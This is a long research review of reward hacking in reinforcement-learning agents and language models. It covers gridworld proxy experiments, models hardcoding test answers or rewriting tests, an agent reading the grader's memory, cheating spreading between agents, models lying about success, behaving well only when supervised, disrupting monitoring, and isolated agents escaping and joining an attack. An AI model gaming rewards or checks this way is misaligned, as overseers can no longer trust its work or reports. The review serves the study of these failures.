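For a case to reach a catalogue, someone has to notice it, think it worth reporting and pass it on. According to Lehman and colleagues, many cases don't get that far because researchers often see such behaviour as an obstacle to the question they are studying, and papers usually report only the final, successful experiments. The selection also favours certain kinds of failure. Suppose 100 agents fail in funny, obvious ways and 100 in dull, subtle ways. If people notice 90% of the obvious failures and report a fifth of those, 18 reach the catalogue. If they notice 10% of the subtle ones and report a twentieth of those, the expected number is 0.5. Obvious failures would then appear 36 times as common as subtle ones, although both happened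 equally often.

The call for *AI Finds A Way* strengthened this tendency by asking for cases in which AI "surprised its creators, especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and by including a sample story to show how surprising a case should be.

Catalogues are just as unreliable for measuring trends. Krakovna's list doubled in length between 2018 and 2020, but the later copy is hardly any longer. This pattern probably reflects how many people filled in the form and how much time Krakovna had to maintain the list, rather than gaming spreading quickly and then almost stopping.

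A large dataset isn't enough to estimate how often hacking occurs, because someone has to label the records. METR found that the best automated monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 runs were hacks, a monitor that caught 85% of them with that false-positive rate would flag 85 hacks and 495 honest runs. Counting all 580 flags as hacks would overstate the total almost sixfold, so people still have to review the flagged runs.

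Severity is harder still to judge, because most of the stories come from games and simulators, where failures do no damage. One exception in *AI Finds A Way* is a controller for an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed, but they asked the researchers never to do it again. The researchers then retrained the controller without access to those coils.

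## Controlled experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Few case reports measure how much an agent lost by following a flawed reward, because nobody had written down the true one. In an experiment, a researcher can write both the true reward and a flawed proxy before training, then train the agent on the proxy and score it on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether training ever reaches the bad policies, and they recommend extensive experiments on what makes reward hacking likely and severe.

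### A score the agent can't see

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of worlds for such experiments. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* scores how well it does what the designers wanted.

One world is a small version of the CoastRunners boat race. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which have clockwise arrows. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point at every step. The hidden score depends on the boat's progress around the track.

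| Behaviour over 100 steps | Arrow cells entered clockwise | Visible reward | Laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sail around the track | 50 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 12.5 |
| Step on and off one arrow cell | 50 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 0 |

The two behaviours earn the same reward at every step, so discounting doesn't favour one over the other either. Leike and colleagues point out that the reward isn't potential-based. A potential-based reward would subtract the 3 points when the boat reversed. Because the behaviours earn equal reward, an agent that maximised it perfectly could do either. Both of the learning algorithms they tested ended up dithering, perhaps because a two-cell routine is easier to find than an eight-cell one.

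In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. A watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so it stays wet for about 33 steps on average. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent, and the hidden score counts those that are. One cell contains a bucket, which covers the agent's head while it stands there and makes every tomato look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket, much as the NetHack agent learned to hallucinate.

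An agent that knows only its reward can't tell the bucket from a sprinkler that waters everything at once, so the test may seem unfair. Leike and colleagues accept this and expected both algorithms to fail. They built the worlds to test agents that are guided by something besides the reward, such as human feedback or a general bias towards reversible actions.

### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the same design in larger simulations and asked how the harm changes as agents become more capable. They used four worlds:

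- motorway traffic in which the agent controls a few of the cars
- a pandemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, where the agent can tighten or loosen restrictions every day
- a diabetic patient whose insulin dose the agent sets every five minutes
- the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies

The experiments used nine proxy rewards with three kinds of flaw. *Misweighting* means that the proxy includes the right aims but gives them the wrong importance. An *ontological* flaw means that it uses a different measure for the same aim, such as average speed instead of journey time. A *scope* flaw means that it measures over too small an area or too short a time. For instance, a city that monitors only its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

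For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the world.

| World | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
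| Traffic | Uses average speed for journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
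| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. This might mean that measuring the wrong thing is more dangerous than getting the weights wrong, but four examples of each are too few to tell. The categories also overlap, since ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

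### The car that never merges

The blocked slip roads in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, where average speed stood in for journey time, came from this study.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway, and the agent controls another car waiting to join them. If the agent's car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other 20 travel at 22.

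| | Average speed (metres per second) | Average journey time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car merges | 20.0 | 50 |
| The car waits for 5 minutes | 21.0 | 58 |
| The car waits for 10 minutes | 21.0 | 72 |

A stationary car can't lower the average speed by much, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time can grow without limit.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a *phase transition*. It worries them because someone who extrapolated from tests of small networks would have had little warning of it. The change may be abrupt because nothing between merging and stopping is useful, as a car that hesitates would hold up the others without getting home sooner. How sudden the change looks also depends on how many network sizes the researchers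 tried.

In the pandemic simulation, the larger network introduced restrictions earlier, before many people were in hospital. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on the proxy. The true reward fell because it also penalised restrictions that would be politically unpopular because few people seemed to be ill. A public health official might well prefer the larger network's policy, so this is a failure only if one accepts the experimenters' penalty for unpopular measures.

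Pan and colleagues also tested three programs designed to detect the bad policies. Each detector compared a policy's choices with those of a smaller network that people had checked. A detector's score was how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best score for any flaw was 89%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one flaw.

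### Proxies that did no harm

The Riverraid proxy that penalised shooting rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while firing as little as possible. Pan and colleagues call this a "pacifist run". The true reward was the game score, which players normally raise by destroying enemies. Larger networks did shoot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer, and the game gives points for passing checkpoints. Their true reward therefore rose. (Some agents did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anything.)

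The harmful proxies were also plausible measures of performance. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and compared the proxy and true returns across the runs. The correlation was usually positive, even where training had lowered the true reward. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy.

These correlations compare different runs of a single policy so, like the correlation in normal traffic, they don't show what will happen when the policy changes. Still, the pairs of rewards with the highest correlations showed no hacking, and those with negative correlations showed the most.

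### Bad reward or poor learning?

An agent that behaves badly under a flawed reward may simply have learned badly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. The goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away, and gives a reward of 10. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode and normally give a reward of −10. Any other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

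Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit. If that reward is R, the returns are:

walking to the goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

walking to a pit: 0.95³ × R − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

The two are equal when R is 7.774. Above this threshold, the best policy is to walk into a pit.

| Reward for a pit | Return from the goal | Return from a pit | Best policy | What the agent learned |
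| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

At 20, the agent has learned its task perfectly, but the reward is wrong. At 5, going to the goal would have earned it more, but every training episode ended in a pit before it could discover this. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits first mistaking it for reward hacking.

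The reward is still partly responsible, because the same algorithm found the goal when the penalty for falling into a pit was 10. The edited reward of 5 also makes falling into a pit better than wandering forever, which has a return of −2, whereas under the original reward it is much worse. The edited reward therefore ranks some behaviours wrongly, even though its best policy is right. Skalse and Abate's stricter standard, that a reward should rank *all* policies correctly, makes a practical difference in cases like this.

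In larger worlds, nobody can compute the best policy, but researchers can train the same algorithm on the true reward to check whether the proxy is causing poor results. Laidlaw and colleagues did this when they repeated Pan and colleagues' pandemic experiment. The true return was −29.57 after training on the proxy and −2.65 after training on the true reward. In a version of the tomato world, the corresponding returns were 2.35 and 8.54. The algorithm could evidently learn both tasks, so the proxy caused the lower returns.

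The two explanations are easy to confuse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text and trained small language models on them. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. But a larger model, tested without further training, did sail laps, and its visible reward was only 24. If the training episodes were as long as the test episodes, discovering laps would have gained the smaller models almost nothing, so the main problem was still that the reward was nearly the same for both behaviours.

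On an island where the visible reward and the hidden score were identical, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the episode, so the model lost fewer points than it would have by wandering about and losing one at every step. Poor exploration explains this better than gaming does, because a model that had learned properly would have walked to the goal.

### Repairing a known flaw

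An experimenter who knows a reward's flaw can test a repair against it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot has 40 steps to pick up four patches of dirt and carry them to a bin, one at a time. It can also cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, which can reach 24. The true reward is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

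A robot trained on the sensor's count covered two patches and delivered none, finishing with a reading of 23. Penalties of 2 points for covering a patch and 2 points for still carrying dirt at the end fixed this. With the penalties, the robot also finished with a reading of 23, but it delivered two patches and covered none.

The repair comes with a small proof. Any patch that no longer looks dirty is under a rug, in the bin or in the robot, so:

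patches that no longer look dirty = delivered + covered + still carried

The penalty applies to the last two terms, which are exactly the gap between the proxy and the true reward. If a designer allowed at most one such violation per episode, the number of deliveries could fall at most one below the sensor's count of removed patches. The experiment used the penalty instead of a strict limit, so it didn't test this guarantee.

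The comparison may also overstate the penalty's benefit. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never received. Nobody tested the demonstrations without the penalty. Both robots trained in a single room layout. The published figures also don't quite agree. A sensor reading of 23 means three patches no longer looked dirty, but the check of the equation counts only two for the first robot.

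The equation gives the true reward by subtracting 1 point for each violation from the sensor's count of removed patches. So repairing the reward meant writing the true one, which the designer could do because they could list every way to cheat.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a repair that doesn't penalise particular cheats. Their agent starts by learning from experience that contains no hacking. After that, whenever a reward differs from what the agent predicts, the program does the following:

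1. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It scores both copies using the agent's existing estimates of what is valuable.
3. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

Opryshko and colleagues tried this in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm could collect 50 extra points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Ordinary agents exploited the flaws, while the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in the gridworlds, the hack-free experience came from copies without the loopholes, so somebody had to know where the loopholes were. The robot tasks needed less preparation because random movements rarely triggered the bonuses.

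### Do stronger agents game more?

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network isn't always a more capable agent, so they also tried three other measures of ability, including length of training. With the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with this proxy. The count of five harmful proxies out of nine therefore depends on the measure of ability.

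The other two measures were finer control of the cars' acceleration and more testing for infections in the pandemic. Both lowered the true reward (only slightly in the pandemic) without clearly raising the proxy reward. So these agents hadn't become better at exploiting the proxy, but seem to have moved between policies that it scored about equally.

How far ahead an agent looks can also affect how much it exploits a flawed reward. *MONA* (2025) tests a training method of the same name that limits how far ahead the agent looks. In one gridworld, the agent can cheat by pushing boxes in front of a camera. When it needed more boxes to block the view, it could look further ahead without learning to cheat. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that the true reward fell less for short-sighted agents.

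Çağatan and Zhao found that larger models didn't avoid gaming, but their result in one gridworld is more complicated. The shortest route to a 50-point goal there crosses a cell with a 30-point fine. The visible reward includes the fine only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, but the hidden score always includes it.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
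| 7 billion numbers (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 | 15 |
| 14 billion numbers | about 40 | about 25 | 15 |

A difference of 15 is half the fine, which suggests that both models crossed the cell in nearly every unsupervised episode. But a model that also crossed it in every supervised episode couldn't average more than 35 points. The larger model must therefore have avoided the cell in many of the supervised episodes. It had learned to behave well mainly when the supervisor was there, yet its hidden score was also higher. Someone could use this result to argue either that the stronger model games more or that it does better. (The researchers stopped training the larger model before its results had settled.)

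*SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents with stronger language models gamed their tests less, though even the strongest gamed them to some extent. Ability helps an agent both do the intended task and exploit loopholes, as it did in Minecraft, so we have no reason to expect the same trend everywhere.

### Who chooses the flaw

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose both the proxy and the true reward, and the insulin task shows that this choice can change which behaviour counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much extra insulin that treatment cost more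 overall. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the true reward and used a proxy that prioritised the cost of insulin. A network that kept patients healthier at greater expense would therefore fail in the first experiment and succeed in the second.

The flaws were deliberate, so "five of nine" isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Karwowski and colleagues generated rewards at random instead of choosing the flaws, but random rewards don't resemble the ones designers write. They also used a method that solves small environments almost exactly, so poor exploration can't explain why the true return fell in some of their tests. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* requires the designer to guess how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, rather than what the flaw is.

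The size of the worlds may bias the results in either direction. In the cleaning gridworld, covering dirt takes one action, so an agent can find the loophole by chance almost immediately. The NetHack agent had to survive for thousands of turns to use its loophole. Small worlds may therefore exaggerate how easily agents find a given flaw. But they contain few objects and actions, so a larger world could have many more flaws to find.

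## Language models: gaming in training, in tests and in use

A language model working as a software agent can try far more things than a robot in a gridworld. It can write programs, read files and run commands, and the files it can access sometimes include the tests that determine its reward.

### Why developers went back to written rewards

For several years, developers trained chatbots mainly with learned reward models, much as Christiano and colleagues had trained Hopper to flip. This suited tasks such as writing a tactful reply, which nobody could score with a formula. In mathematics and programming, however, a short program can often check the result. Training on such checks, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, made written reward functions central to AI training again.

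The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model that reasons at length before answering, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward for the first version, R1-Zero, had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or whether a program passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning and the answer appeared between the right markers. The reward didn't specify how the model should reason. During training, the model's score on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

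DeepSeek left learned reward models out of this training because it had seen models exploit them when training ran long enough, and because retraining reward models is expensive. A month earlier, the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had called the alternative, rule-based checking, "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Wang and colleagues are less confident, because such checks may encourage a model to guess or misuse its tools.

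Written rules also leave things out. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its reward did not penalise this. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek had no reliable rule for tasks such as writing, so it used reward models instead. It used them only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

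### Code that passes its tests

Suppose that a model has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that the year must be divisible by 4, and a year that ends a century must also be divisible by 400. The reward is 1 if the function gives the right answers for 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 1900 (no), and 0 otherwise. This function earns the full reward:

```
def is_leap(year):
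    return year == 2024
```

| Function | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | Reward | Correct for the years 2001 to 2400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 400 of 400 |
| "Divisible by 4" | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 | 397 of 400 |
| "The year is 2024" | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 304 of 400 |

The second function contains an honest mistake that gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400, and it receives no reward. The third misses 96 of the 97 leap years in the same period. A test for 2028 would catch it, but a model that can see the tests could add 2028 to its function too.

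DeepSeek's training algorithm shows what happens next. For each problem, the model produces 16 answers, and the algorithm gives each one a score:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

As with the corridor robot, training makes above-average attempts more likely. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model. Its 14 honest attempts fail, but two answers that copy the expected results pass. The average reward is 0.125. Measured in standard deviations from that average, the copied answers score about 2.6 and the honest attempts about −0.4, so training makes cheating more likely. If the honest attempts had also passed, all the rewards would have been equal and training would have favoured neither approach. This kind of training therefore strengthens cheating mainly on problems that the model can't solve.

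Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat that the model has already produced, but training samples a great many answers. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A cheat that turned up once in 100,000 answers would have appeared about 53 times.

### How a few cheats spread through training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle to measure how cheating spreads. The model has to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. So it can also pass by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends on the test and some basic formatting. A separate check against the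 original puzzle gives the true reward, which the model never receives.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight small open models directly on this reward, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then added a common preliminary step, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes tampered with the test when it couldn't find a solution. The filter missed the cheats because it used the same test as the reward.

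The few bad examples were enough to make one of the six honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheat on 96% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training, its cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on the same examples, cheats included, but hardly ever cheated.

The proportion of cheats among the examples also matters. Khalifa and colleagues varied it in three smaller models while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. The rapid rise in cheating came later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%, and in two of the three models cheating also settled at a lower level.

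The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without any examples changed the target instead.

The habit carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. There they wrote the expected answers into their programs, as in the leap-year example. An AI judge estimated how many of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats:

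| Model | Before training | After training on the puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than a single trick. The figures are rough, because the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial. The figures also leave out programs that failed the visible tests, so a model that became worse at honest programming would get a higher cheating figure even if it cheated no more often.

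Cheating fell when any edit that made the test pass without a real solution was penalised, and the model's honest performance kept improving. The largest reduction on HumanEval was from 38% to 15%. The penalty was possible because the program could detect every cheat by comparing the files before and after, much as the designer of the cleaning gridworld could list every way to hide dirt. Forbidding the model to change the tests worked less well. Cheating fell, but under the stricter of two wordings the model also stopped solving puzzles.

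### Gaming outside programming

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve code. In one, a customer service bot had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a rival assistant. In a third, a sales agent had access to several invalid sales that would let it reach its quota.

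Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 gamed most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often. Most of these models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

The more lasting result is that gaming increased after reinforcement learning for reasoning in all four open models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested before and after training. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, so a model that gamed in 10% of trials before training would have gamed in between 13% and 27% afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which would make sense if the training consisted largely of mathematics and code.

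Part of the increase may only reflect greater ability. Before the extra training, some models struggled with the more complicated settings, so they couldn't have gamed them. The researchers had no access to the original training, so they can't tell whether the models had been rewarded for cheating or learning to reason has this effect by itself.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the designs and main analyses in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

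Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, as if a leap-year test insisted that 2023 was a leap year. Correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work. These results come from several of the experiments:

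| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the cheat itself may show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. On the other hand, an anonymous snippet containing a working cheat raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and some agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record.

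A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating, but mainly when it came before the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

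Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 didn't follow this pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. This result isn't a sound basis for ranking companies, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Effects on other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else changes when a model learns to cheat in environments taken from real training. Rogero (2026) summarises the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The models became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

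A stranger remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so rewarding it doesn't train it to break them. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why this works and that later research has found gaps in the method.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger follow-up experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems outside its task to obtain the answers, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The model never made such attacks before this training, so the training is a plausible cause.

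In tests without a clear grader, however, the trained model seemed well behaved, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research. That differs from the 2025 result. They deliberately chose flawed environments, so the experiment shows what can happen when gaming goes unchecked, not what ordinary training produces.

Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect anything wrong with the model using ordinary alignment tests. Anthropic described the same difficulty after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, saying that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

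### Gaming that testers and users have seen

In the studies above, researchers built the loophole or chose environments because they had one. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which concentrates on OpenAI's o3, METR looked for gaming in tasks that it had tried to make robust against cheating. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring system's memory for that answer and returned it without computing anything. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

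o3 did such things much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to get around. The tasks may also have been harder.

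Later figures, all of which Rogero reports, vary just as much:

| Model and setting | Who examined it | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on early MirrorCode tasks | METR | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Cursor, a maker of coding tools | 63% of successful solutions retrieved a known answer |
| Coding sessions with real users | Transluce, a research organisation | Severe cheating in nearly 2% |

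Cursor's figure depends on what counts as gaming. Looking up a published fix is a normal part of a programmer's job, but the benchmark was supposed to test whether the model could work out the fix itself. Transluce's figure covers sessions in which the model lied about having succeeded or weakened the checks on its work, which is harder to explain innocently.

In use, models can game people's approval as well as tests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' approval is a reasonable proxy for a helpful answer, but people also approve of being told that they are right. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened the reward that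 kept flattery in check.

A reward can also favour something nobody thought about. Rogero describes how OpenAI used a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the trained models mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and several of them became fixated on goblins.

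In the most serious case, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a security evaluation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

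### Why experimental and observed rates differ

The highest experimental rates, 94% for agents that saw an accepted cheat and 96% on the number puzzle, are far above METR's 0.7% and Transluce's 2%. The main reason is probably the choice of tasks. Suppose a model can't solve 5% of ordinary tasks honestly, and it cheats on 80% of such tasks and never on others. The same behaviour would give a cheating rate of 80% in an experiment that used only tasks it can't solve honestly, but 4% in a survey of ordinary tasks.

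This also explains why some observed rates are as high as the experimental ones. RE-Bench and MirrorCode weren't designed to provoke cheating, but they may resemble the experiments in the ways that matter, with hard tasks and scoring that the agent can access. Conversely, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone on impossible problems with clear instructions. When a task has a loophole, the task's difficulty seems to matter more than whether a researcher planted the loophole.

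The percentages also have different denominators. Khalifa and colleagues' HumanEval figures and Cursor's 63% are shares of successful solutions, METR's figures are shares of all runs, Transluce's is a share of conversations, and Bercovich and colleagues' 18% for Terminal Wrench is a share of tasks. If Claude Opus 4.8 Max had solved half of its tasks, Cursor's 63% would amount to about 32% of attempts.

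Observation probably also misses more cases than the number puzzle, where a program compares every answer with the original problem. METR had to search for cheating. When it tested two search methods on runs by an older model, they found five cheats between them, but one method missed one and the other missed two. Cheating is also harder to detect when agents don't describe what they are doing. Belenky and colleagues report that AI judges, when allowed to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, caught 62% of recorded hacks with the agents' messages and 44% without them.

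The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites one report in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's models, and another in which they did, except for Anthropic's. *SpecBench* found that more capable models cheated less.

### Does it help if the model understands what people mean?

The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that it was supposed to finish one. A language model can explain what a race is and why nobody wants a leap-year function that recognises only 2024, so it is reasonable to hope that it would do what people meant and not exploit loopholes.

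METR tested this by asking o3 about its own cheating. After o3 had produced the plan to find the stored answer, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR also added various sentences to the instructions for another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
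| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The result is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, since the request not to cheat is about as clear as it could be. But o3 didn't always recognise its cheating, and on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted. METR also accepts that models may treat its tasks as a kind of game in which unusual solutions are welcome, and that it was probably obvious that the Alzheimer's story was contrived.

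A model's understanding of what the user wants can influence which answers it tries, and the reward then determines which of those answers become more likely. DeepSeek's formula takes only the reward from each answer, so a cheat that the model knows is a cheat gets the same score as one it believes is a solution. Training can't reinforce cheating if the model's understanding keeps it from ever trying to cheat. But if the model cheats occasionally, training can gradually turn cheating into a habit without making the model any less able to say what the user wanted.

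Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the two separately. The researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader rewarded, then gave it tasks in which these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. Vaid's sentence about acceptance had a similar effect. The agents already had a clear rule against cheating, and the sentence added only information about how the system would judge their work.

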